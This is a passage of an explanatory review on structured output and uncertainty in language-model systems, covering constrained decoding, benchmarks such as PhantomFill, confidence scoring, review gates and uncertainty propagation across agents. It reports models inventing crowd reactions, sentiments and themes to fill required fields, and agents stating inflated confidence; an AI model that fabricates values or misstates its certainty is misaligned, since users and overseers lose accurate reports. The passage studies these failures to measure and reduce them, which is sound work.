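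Developers use schemas because prose is hard for programs to process. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) tested six small open models on extracting camera settings from descriptions of photographs. A strict parser (the program that reads the JSON) rejected many correct answers because the model had put formatting marks around the data or added a comment. One Qwen model scored 0.42 out of 1 with a strict parser and 0.59 after a simple clean-up of the same answers.

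Putting the schema in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so some products use grammar-constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software finds which tokens could still lead to a valid form. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to one. An allowed token that had probability p now has probability p/Z, where Z is the total probability the model originally gave to all the allowed tokens.

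Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that forcing a model's output into a fixed form can't reduce the chance of a right answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer fits the form. The constraint divides the probability of each allowed output by the total probability of all allowed outputs. That total is never more than 1, so the division can't lower a probability. Their tests on 11 open models suggest that the accuracy losses in earlier studies came mostly from differences in prompts and formats.

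The proof does not apply when the form excludes the right answer. Suppose a boiler manual doesn't mention a warranty, and the model gives 90% to "unknown", 6% to 2 and 4% to 5. If the field accepts only whole numbers, Z, the total probability of the allowed answers, is 0.1, and the probabilities become 60% for 2 and 40% for 5. A model that had originally given 60% to 2 and 40% to 5 would produce the same result.

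Output can match the required format and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Some models fill in fields that should stay empty, which *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) calls "over-extraction". *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms, and even the best one invented entries for 7% of the blank fields, although it could have left them empty.

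### A question with no answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when the form doesn't allow an empty value. The main inputs were 40 social media posts that came with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the input. Each model got the same posts and the same question in three formats:

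- prose, in two to four sentences;
- a JSON form with an escape value for every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- a JSON form with required fields and no escape value, which asked for a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

Any specific claim about the replies was necessarily made up, so a short program could score the forms by checking whether the fields held anything other than an escape value. Only the prose needed a language model as judge, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. Usman also included control posts with three replies that clearly pointed the same way, so that a model that declined everything would fail on them.

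The table gives the share of answers with invented content:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
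| Five other open models | 82–100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the answer format changed between these trials. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers. When it had to fill in data fields, it never invented one if the fields allowed a value for "I don't know", and always did if they didn't. Without that option, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

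Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. This fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other models. Eight of the nine open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so required fields could hardly raise the rate.

Even when offered an escape value, most models still invented content in 58% to 100% of trials. The exceptions were GPT-5.5 and Opus, which nearly always used it. Usman also tested five of the open models with constrained decoding that permitted the escape value, and all five invented content in every trial. They never used the escape value in the fields for sentiment, themes or quotes, but they used it 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was.

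Usman takes this to mean that the models notice the option and avoid it whenever choosing it would mean giving no answer. The counts can't establish that, because the models may treat the number of likes as better evidence about sentiment than about controversy.

Instructions often failed too. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment had cut the rate of invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it filled the form with nulls, and Opus mostly avoided inventing with or without the instruction. There were only ten trials per model, but a team that tested such an instruction in a chat window should test it again after switching to forms.

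### Closed lists and text fields

A second set of inputs shows which fields cause the problem. It consisted of 20 customer support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no call transcript. The form required the customer's sentiment (chosen from a fixed list), the main complaints (a list) and a representative quote (free text).

GPT-5.5 made up the sentiment in all 20 trials and the complaints in three, but it never made up the quote. It inferred that a customer was "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It wrote "no quote available" in the quote field.

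A text field can hold a disclaimer, but a closed list accepts only its own entries. Usman argues that lists with a minimum number of items also leave no room for a hedge. But GPT-5.5 invented no complaints in 17 of 20 trials, so the complaints field must have been able to hold an honest answer.

A disclaimer in a text field is still worse than a null, which software can test for much more reliably. A person understands "no quote available", but a program that counts quotes will count it as one, and another program might print it in a report as the customer's words. Usman recommends adding an escape value to every required closed list, which takes a developer almost no work, and then measuring whether the chosen model uses it.

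The headline rates count every form with at least one invented value, so GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the tickets even though the sentiment field was the only one it got wrong every time.

All three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets in any format, including Sonnet, which had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of the forms about posts. When the ticket included a transcript, all four frontier models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models were not just refusing everything. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing a customer's words more than it discourages inventing a crowd's reaction. The ticket form also asked for a customer's exact words, which the post form did not. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a model that invents nothing on one form will invent nothing on another.

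### Refusals that look like faults

Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 0% in the last column of the table because in all 40 trials it refused to fill in the required form and explained why in prose. This was honest, but a program that expects JSON can't parse the explanation and reports an error, much as it would for a missing bracket.

An engineer who sees that parsing error has little reason to suspect a refusal. In Kotte's test, 20% to 30% of the parsing failures came from models that had wrapped the data in conversational text without refusing. The engineer might have the software retry until something parses, or switch to a model that always completes the form. If only valid forms counted, GPT-5.5 would beat Haiku 40 to 0, even though all 40 forms contained invented information. Constrained decoding would eliminate the parsing errors by preventing the model from writing a refusal.

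On the tickets, Opus 4.8 instead returned valid JSON with its own fields, including a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A strict program would still reject this because the expected fields are missing, but a developer could easily write a rule to recognise it. In the table, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value produced neither invented content nor broken forms.

### How far the PhantomFill results go

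The paper's abstract overstates its results in two places. It says GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", but the model invented no quotes in the 20 ticket trials. It also says all nine open models ignore the escape value, but Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials.

The samples are small, with about 40 trials per cell for the posts and 20 for the tickets. They are enough to establish GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, since the 95% confidence interval for the second figure starts at 91%, but too small to distinguish Opus's 9% from its 13%. Usman generated all the inputs from templates, in English. Real documents probably contain a partial hint more often than no evidence at all, and models may treat the two differently.

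Usman tested the four frontier models through command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that such instructions would make the effect look smaller, but they could just as well push a model towards complete, well-formed output. He also gave these models the schemas only in the prompt, so the results don't show what GPT-5.5 would do if its provider enforced the schema.

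### When small models do abstain

Small models sometimes use an escape value. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three of them factual questions with five passages of text and used constrained decoding to enforce a form in which one field could hold only "answer" or "abstain". When the passages didn't contain the answer and the prompt explained when to abstain, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered at most 1% of the questions. The same two models had invented content every time in Usman's enforced trials.

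The explicit rule explains little of this difference, because without it the two models still answered fewer than 4% of the questions. The separate decision field may have helped by making the models decide whether to abstain separately from giving an answer. A missing fact may also be easier to recognise than a missing reaction when thousands of likes seem to suggest one. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but a separate decision field would be easy to try.

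The escape value worked much less well when the evidence was wrong. When Setiawan planted a passage supporting a false answer, the three models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, despite the rule. "Insufficient evidence" describes that situation poorly, because the passage seems to contain enough to answer the question.

Forcing a model's output into a fixed format can itself make the model abstain less often. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small models on choosing a software tool from a closed list that included "None". In four of six tests, the models correctly chose "None" less often when constrained decoding enforced the format than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points.

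### Forms enforced by model providers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding as a service. The developer sends a schema, and the provider turns it into rules for which tokens the model may write. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on 35 PDF documents, using five schemas of 12 to 369 fields. It is a different benchmark from the *ExtractBench* by Zhang and Lyjak's team.

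With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced a valid form. With the provider's enforcement, which is supposed to guarantee valid output, only 77 (37%) did, mainly because providers accept only some schemas. All three rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid forms when it was in the prompt. Without the résumés, the totals are 81 and 77 out of 168, so enforcement made little overall difference. The 369-field schema, for companies' financial filings, produced no valid forms with either method.

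Ferguson and colleagues suggest that enforcement may also distract a model from the document. With enforcement, GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. But its score on research papers rose from 0% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, so the effect is unlikely to be general.

When a schema is rejected, the failure is visible and no false value enters a database. False values become a risk if a developer then simplifies the schema and drops the escape values. Without null, a form can't record the difference between "the document has no answer" and "the model skipped this field". The benchmark's scoring distinguishes a field with a value, a field that is explicitly null and a field that is missing from the output. It counts an invented value for an empty field as a hallucination, and a missing value that the document does contain as an omission.

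### Two readings of the same document

An escape value only lets the model answer or decline. A confidence score can record how sure the model is of an answer. In the boiler example, the form could hold `warranty_years: 2` and `confidence: 0.6`.

A confidence score based on token probabilities can mislead when the model works from a scanned document. If the scan turns a 3 into an 8, the model may copy the 8 and give it a high probability. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) therefore presents ExtractConf, a system that combines the model's probabilities with other evidence.

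The system has GPT-4o read each document twice. In the first pass, the model fills in every field and tends to invent values for those missing from the document. In the second, it lists the values it finds and tends to miss those that don't stand out. There is reason to doubt a value if the two passes disagree on it or if only the first pass gives one. A classifier trained on fields with known answers then combines 40 measures, including the agreement between the passes, the token probabilities, the legibility of the scanned text and where on the page each pass found its value.

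Kumar tested the system on 267 invoice fields, 73% of which GPT-4o had got right. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct field gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Source of the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
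| Classifier using agreement between the two passes | 0.828 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier using legibility of the text | 0.896 |
| Everything except the second pass | 0.911 |
| Full system | 0.928 |

The full system clearly beat the three simple scores. Much of that gain seems to come from training on labelled invoices, since a trained classifier that used only token probabilities and related measures reached an AUC of 0.880. The second pass added only 0.017 to the AUC, but it reduced Kumar's measure of errors among accepted fields by about a third. The test set contained only about 70 wrong fields, so small differences in the table may not appear on other data. Without retraining, the AUC was 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts.

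Scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. The system's raw scores differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 0.20, and adjusting them using separate data reduced the average difference to 0.03.

### Ratings from a second model

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, have a second model check the first one's work. Their method, CONSTRUCT, needs no labelled examples and no token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. The second model sees the document, the schema and the completed form, and answers five separate prompts:

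- Two ask it to rate every field.
- Two ask it to list suspect fields and rate the form as a whole.
- One asks it to argue that the form is wrong and then rate the whole.

Two checks each give a field 0.1 if it is on a list of suspects and 0.9 if it is not. The final score is the average of these two values and the field's two ratings. A field that passes every check therefore gets the highest possible score, (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95, but this is not a measured 95% chance of being right.

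In one case, GPT-4.1-mini extracted data from a sentence beginning "Crestview could sell its stake in us". It left the company field null and entered "us" as a location. CONSTRUCT scored the company field 0.05, the location field 0.19 and the other five fields 0.95, so it caught both the wrong null and the wrong value. An escape value can't reveal a wrong null by itself, because a null looks the same whether the document has no answer or the model missed it.

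Goh and Mueller tested the method on the output of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. It separated right fields from wrong ones better than either a single prompt that rated all the fields at once or a separate prompt for each field, which costs more. Removing any one of the method's five prompts lowered the results by 3.2% to 5.7%. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring, and they wrote or corrected the test data themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

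Their results also show why a score for the whole document is too coarse. On a task with 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 46% of the documents. Even a score that flagged exactly the documents with errors would send the other 54% to a reviewer without showing which of the 56 fields to check.

### From a score to a decision

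A confidence score helps only if the product uses it, usually through a gate that accepts or rejects each field and sends the rejected values to a person. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested whether such a gate could keep the error rate among accepted fields below 10%. The test used 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. The set was hard, and automatic marking counted only 49% of the fields as correct.

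The standard method uses receipts with known answers to find the lowest threshold at which (1 + errors)/(1 + accepted fields) is at most 0.10. It treats each field as independent evidence, but a badly printed receipt can spoil many fields at once, and the fields provided only about as much evidence as half that number of independent ones. Another mistake was to train the score and choose the threshold on the same receipts. In one such test, 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong.

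With different receipts for the two steps, the gate accepted about 32% of the fields, and 9.6% of those were wrong on average. Gurram divided the receipts at random 40 times, and the error rate went above 10% in 19 of the divisions. A stricter method, which treats each receipt as one piece of evidence, accepted only 6% of the fields.

These figures probably overstate the errors, because the automatic marking had counted some correct values as wrong. Three people checked a sample of the fields that the practical version had accepted and found only 1.3% wrong. The gate still sent about two thirds of the fields to a reviewer.

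With a score instead of an escape value, a reviewer can see which fields to check first, and the product's owner can change the threshold later without running the model again. A score also doesn't depend on how readily the extracting model declines to answer, which Usman found to be uneven. But a low score leaves the doubtful value in place. If a form holds the sentiment "mixed" with a confidence of 0.2, a program that reads only the sentiment field will treat "mixed" as a fact.

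Kotte's system deals with this by combining the two. A small second model scores each value, and the software replaces the value with null if no candidate scores high enough. It withheld 8.7% of the fields in the camera test, and 91.3% of those decisions avoided an error. That test covered a single subject and small open models, so the rates may not carry over to invoices or medical forms. The null also erases the model's best guess, which a reviewer might have found useful, so keeping the guess requires another field.

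## Passing results between models and tools

Storing a model's output in a database field is one kind of handoff. An AI agent, which uses a language model to work through a task in steps, makes many handoffs. It may write a search query, read the results, pass a summary to another model and act on the reply. Even if each component estimates its own uncertainty well, the final answer can be far too confident, because the estimates usually aren't passed along with the results.

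### What the next component can't see

Suppose the boiler's owner asks an agent whether a repair is under warranty, and the agent can search either the manufacturer's website or the owner's saved documents. The model calls the website tool whether it gives the website a probability of 51% or 99%, with the rest going to the documents. The tool runs the same search in both cases, so its results don't show how close the decision was.

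Doubt also gets lost when a component judges its own work without allowing for errors in its input. In another invented example, a reading model extracts the length of the warranty, and a decision model uses it to work out whether the repair is covered. The reading model is right with probability 0.6. The decision model is right 95% of the time if the length is right. If the length is wrong, it is still right 10% of the time, because a few repairs have the same answer under either length. The chance that the final decision is right is

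0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

The decision model may still report 95%, since it received a plain "2" and reasoned soundly from it. That figure accurately estimates how often the reasoning succeeds when the number is right, but it is 34 percentage points too high as an estimate for the final answer.

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.95 gives 57%, which is much closer to the actual 61%. The other four points come from cases in which a wrong length happens to lead to the right decision. But multiplying isn't always safe. Suppose the developers had tested the decision model on real cases, including ones with bad inputs, and found it right 61% of the time. A model that always reported 61% would be perfectly calibrated. Multiplying this by 0.6 would give 37%, because it would count the reading errors twice. To combine two scores, a developer has to know whether each one assumes that the input was correct.

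### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the format of a handoff can make a weak decision look strong. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks as if someone had checked it. The next component then treats the result as more reliable than it is.

In one of their examples, an agent has to find where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. Both worked on the soundtrack, so the question has no single answer. But the agent passes on a short summary stating that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, and nothing in it indicates the ambiguity to the next component.

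A model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, but the interface passes on only one output, usually the most probable. Suppose a model gives the same three search queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. If the interface passes on the most probable query, later components receive the same query in both cases. Any score they compute from the query alone must therefore also be the same.

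Shi and colleagues distinguish inheriting uncertainty from re-estimating it. A component inherits uncertainty if the handoff includes some record of it. It re-estimates uncertainty if it receives only the result and has to judge the risk from scratch.

The proof applies only to a component that receives nothing but the query. Most components also receive other information, such as the user's question or the search results, and can use it to detect when the evidence is thin. Re-estimating uncertainty from this information can also be more reliable than passing on the earlier estimate. If the search finds a clear statement of the warranty, it no longer matters that the agent nearly searched somewhere else. But if the results seem clear and are about the wrong boiler, the near-tie may have been the only sign of a problem.

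### Comparing the carriers

Shi and colleagues then tested how much uncertainty different carriers preserve. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model with access to web search, to answer each question 20 times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several pages. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question as uncertain if its answers were widely spread. A downstream predictor then received one final answer to each question, with or without a carrier, and gave the question a risk score. AUC measures how well these scores separated uncertain questions from certain ones.

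| What the predictor received | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a hidden-state vector | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In an analysis of 600 of the questions, 79% counted as uncertain under a strict threshold. If the comparison used the same labels, a predictor that called every question uncertain would have been right about as often as the one given a description in words. The AUC figures don't have this problem, and they show a clear order.

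The same analysis shows that the model's uncertainty was hard to predict from a question's difficulty. HotpotQA rates its questions as easy, medium or hard, and the model was uncertain on 78%, 82% and 77% of them respectively. A rule that made the next component handle hard questions more cautiously would have been almost useless.

The hidden-state vector did best, but this doesn't establish that products need to pass vectors between components. The test involved a single yes-or-no judgment, so the first model's software could read the hidden state, turn it into one number and send that instead. Shi and colleagues mention this option, but they argue that a number can't convey the reason for the doubt, which the next component may need to choose between asking the user and searching again. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test such choices.

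A description in words did better than a score. This may be the more useful result for most products, because a description requires no access to the model's internals and a person can read it.

The experiment was also limited to one small model and one dataset, and a larger model might express its uncertainty better or be less uncertain. The labels measured how much the model's answers disagreed with each other, not whether they were correct. Hidden states are unavailable for most commercial models, and a vector from one model may be meaningless in another. In a separate comparison of several models, Shi and colleagues found that passing an uncertainty signal to the next component consistently reduced that component's overconfidence.

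### Adding up the uncertainty of each step

Another approach is to score every step and combine the scores into an estimate for the whole run. SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, is an early example. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, it computes a weighted sum,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_T u_T,

where u_t is the uncertainty of step t and w_t is a weight that depends on the agent's situation at that step.

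In the warranty example, the reading step has an uncertainty of 0.4 and the decision step 0.05. A monitor that checked only the last step would report 0.05, and a simple average would be 0.225. If SAUP gave the reading step a weight of 0.8 and the decision step 0.2, the total would be 0.33. The total is useful for ranking runs by risk, but it isn't a probability of failure.

SAUP gets its weights from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence with unobserved underlying states. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *UProp* that training this model requires labelled examples from the field in which the agent will work. Matsnev (2026) reports in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that SAUP improved AUC, a measure of how well a score separates failures from successes, by up to 20% over methods that use only the final step.

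### Inherited uncertainty in UProp

UProp, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, needs no labelled examples. It divides the uncertainty of each decision into the decision's own uncertainty and the part it inherits:

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + Σ_{i<t} I(y_t ; y_i | y_{i+1}, …, y_{t−1}, x).

Here x is the task and y_t is the decision at step t. H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the options. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision would reduce uncertainty about the current one. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once all earlier decisions are fixed. The sum is the uncertainty due to the fact that those decisions could have gone differently.

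Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two readings of a question, and it always gives answer A under the first reading and answer B under the second. Once the reading is fixed, the answering step has an entropy of zero. Over many runs, the answers split evenly between A and B, so their entropy is one bit. All of that uncertainty comes from the choice of reading, and a method that checks only the answering step would miss it.

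Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp approximates it by sampling:

1. At each step, the model proposes several decisions.
2. The software picks one at random, according to its probability, and the agent carries it out.
3. This continues until the agent finishes. The software can then repeat the whole run and average the results.

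UProp estimates how much uncertainty a step inherits by comparing the decision the agent carried out at an earlier step with the alternatives it sampled there. The more these differ in meaning, the higher the estimate. UProp also adjusts for the number of steps, since a long run would otherwise look uncertain just because it was long.

This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. That is often reasonable, but two searches that differ by one digit in a boiler's model number can return entirely different manuals. UProp also assumes that the same decisions always get the same response from the environment, which may not be true of a live website.

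Duan and colleagues tested UProp with models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on operating-system tasks and on questions that required several searches. UProp beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3% to 11% in AUC, even after the researchers combined those methods' scores across steps. Its main drawback is the amount of sampling, since ten proposals at each of 20 steps take 200 model outputs for one run. Lin and colleagues note that repeating the run may also be impossible, because an agent that sends a message or deletes a file has changed the conditions for the next attempt.

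### Passing risk through a group of agents

SAUP and UProp follow one agent along one chain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, deal with groups of agents, in which one agent may use messages from several others. Their method represents a run as a graph, with a node for each output and an arrow to every later output that drew on it. The risk that output v is wrong is

r_v = 1 − (1 − u_v) × Π_p (1 − α_pv r_p).

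In this formula, u_v is the agent's own uncertainty, r_p is the risk of an earlier output p, and α_pv is how much the agent accepted that output. The product runs over all the messages the agent used. An output is correct only if the agent makes no new mistake and adopts none from the others.

The agent's own uncertainty can come from its token probabilities or from a confidence it states. After writing its output, each agent also rates how much it relied on each message, from 0 to 1. The method therefore needs no training or repeated runs.

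In the warranty example, u_v is 0.05 and r_p is 0.4. If the decision model accepts the length completely, the formula gives a risk of 43%. The true risk is 39%, which an acceptance of about 0.9 would reproduce. Either figure is a much better warning than the 5% the decision model would report by itself.

Liu and colleagues also give a real case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four painters each worked three eighths of a day for 21 days, and the question was how many hours each one put in. Two agents wrongly divided the 189 hours by four. Another agent gave the correct answer, 189. A summarizing agent accepted the two wrong answers at 0.9 each and the right one at 0.3, then answered 47.25. Its own uncertainty was only 0.10. The wrong answers had uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30 and the right one 0.05, so the formula gives

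1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469.

### How much PropUQ-MAS helped

Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents on mathematics, medical questions and programming, using open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For final answers, the median gain in AUC was 7.3% over the last agent's own score. The method also improved the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly accuracy rises as the most uncertain answers are removed, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The median gain was 41%, but many starting scores were close to zero, which makes percentage gains look large. In one test of intermediate agents, the ratio rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

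Results varied widely between tests. When Qwen3-8B agents answered medical questions in a chain, the AUC of stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791. But the AUC of token probabilities fell from 0.715 to 0.677 when Qwen3-14B agents solved mathematics problems in a chain.

Most of the improvement on the medical questions came from passing the scores forward. When the researchers set every acceptance score to 1, the AUC was still 0.785, which is encouraging for product teams that want a simple method. The acceptance scores still seem to be meaningful, though. When a message was wrong, agents repeated the error 5% of the time if they reported the lowest reliance on it and 97% of the time if they reported the highest.

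On the same medical questions, UProp reached an AUC of 0.650 and took 11.3 seconds per question, while PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities reached 0.842 and took 1.3 seconds. UProp's official code wasn't available, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. Their version did worse than the last agent's token probabilities alone (0.754), and the original might have done better.

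### When steps fail together

Errors in a chain are rarely independent, and all these methods have to account for that. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent whose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the agent completes the task 50% of the time. If the coin instead makes one step succeed exactly when the other fails, the product is still 25% and the agent never completes the task.

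For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Two confidence scores don't contain ρ, so they can't determine the answer.

Lin and colleagues ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs got through the first 20 steps without a mistake, compared with the 49% predicted by multiplying the steps' average success rates as if the steps were independent. Over 50 steps, the figure was 27%, compared with a predicted 14%. The actual figures were higher because mistakes were concentrated in runs that were already going badly.

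Overconfident step scores push their product in the other direction. In chains of four separate questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of their scores. In the only type of chain with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error and correlation for 0.048. The sizes of these two effects will differ between software products, and a team can only measure them by testing complete runs.

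Correlated errors are a particular problem for PropUQ-MAS, which assumes that errors in different messages are independent. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes of its own and fully accepts three messages, each with a 20% risk of error. The formula gives a risk of 49%, but if the messages come from copies of the same model that always fail together, the true risk is 20%. The formula also can't lower the risk when messages agree, because each extra message can only raise it or leave it unchanged. These problems matter more when comparing groups of agents of different sizes than when ranking the runs of one fixed group. UProp estimates the dependence between steps from its samples, while SAUP can reflect it only through its weights.

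### The step counter as a rival

Lin and colleagues reviewed SAUP and UProp but did not test them, because both need information that ordinary single runs don't provide. They used AUC to compare simpler signals: the agent's stated chance of completing the task, the running product of its confidence in each step, and a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far.

| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
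|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, the number of steps an agent took predicted failure better than its stated confidence did, because failing runs went on longer than successful ones. Llama's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.293, which is worse than chance and means that its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

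The step counter doesn't always rank runs better than the model's own signals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the HotpotQA questions, most runs were short and the counter's AUC was 0.495, about the same as guessing. Gemini's signals ranked the runs better, but they were badly calibrated. Its stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.248, twice that of the weaker Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions.

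These results make the published gains harder to interpret, because a method can beat other uncertainty scores partly by tracking the length of a run, which can be measured just by counting steps. Length is unlikely to explain the main PropUQ-MAS results, since every group had four agents. Comparing SAUP and UProp with a step counter would help show how much of their gains comes from length.

Even an accurate warning may come too late if it appears near the end of a run. Among the Qwen3.5-9B household runs with at least one mistake, the first came about 35% of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action was 0.86. In 60% of these runs the agent later undid the damage, meaning that the remaining plan became as short as it had been before the mistake. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded, mostly because the agent had used up too many steps.

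The agent's own warnings were also least reliable at that point. Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Averaging over the whole run would hide much of this error, because the early and late errors partly cancel.

### Keeping doubt in the agent's memory

An agent's memory also passes results from earlier steps to later ones. Agents usually record what they observed, how they reasoned and what they did. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent can store a guess in memory and later present it as a fact if the entry doesn't include a confidence level.

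Uncertainty-aware memory is a simple way to carry a model's uncertainty from one step to the next. At each step, the model states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its concerns, what information might be missing and which alternatives it considered. The software keeps both the confidence and the explanation in the history that the model reads at the next step. An entry about a boiler's warranty might be "Warranty: 2 years. Confidence: 0.6. The manual gives two lengths, and it is unclear which applies to this boiler." The method needs no extra model calls or access to token probabilities, so it works with any commercial model.

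Matsnev compared this memory with a baseline that asks for the same confidence and explanation but leaves them out of the history. The agents worked on household tasks, and half of the requests lacked a necessary detail. A good agent would ask for clarification on those and carry out the rest. Matsnev measured this with F1, which is high only if the agent asks when it should and rarely asks when it shouldn't.

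Matsnev's own method keeps the memory but has the agent report separate numerical scores for its confidence in its action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. If that doubt reaches a threshold, the software makes the agent ask the user. Averaged over five models, this method scored 73% higher than the baseline and 36% higher than uncertainty-aware memory, which implies that the memory alone scored roughly a quarter higher than the baseline. That is a substantial gain for leaving a few sentences in the history, although the test measured whether agents asked for help and not whether their final results were right.

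Splitting the confidence score in two helped further, probably because a single score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the request is unclear. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because there are many shirts or because the user didn't give a size, and it needs to ask the user only about the size.

A memory can only preserve what the agent writes in it, so if the agent records 0.9 confidence in a bad guess, later steps will use that number. The agent's explanation may be more robust than the number, since words also did better than a score in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. In long tasks, the software may have to condense the history, and notes about doubt could then come to sound more certain, as the X-ray findings did when they were repeatedly rewritten.

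### Choosing among several answers

Some products generate several answers and have a second model pick the best. If the second model picks an answer with no hedge, any hedges in the other answers are lost, even though no text was edited.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of hedging each draft, independently, and a judge always picks an unhedged draft when there is one. With a single draft, the user sees a hedge 70% of the time. With four drafts, the user sees a hedge only if all four contain one, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴). With ten drafts, it happens less than 3% of the time. Real judges won't be this consistent, but even a mild preference has more effect as the number of drafts grows.

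Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased against hedges, which is some evidence that the preference exists. Developers use reward models to rank finished answers as well as for training, so the finding applies directly to products that rank answers this way. It is weaker evidence about a general model that receives written grading instructions, because those instructions can change the incentive. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, the strict captioning judge encouraged hedges.

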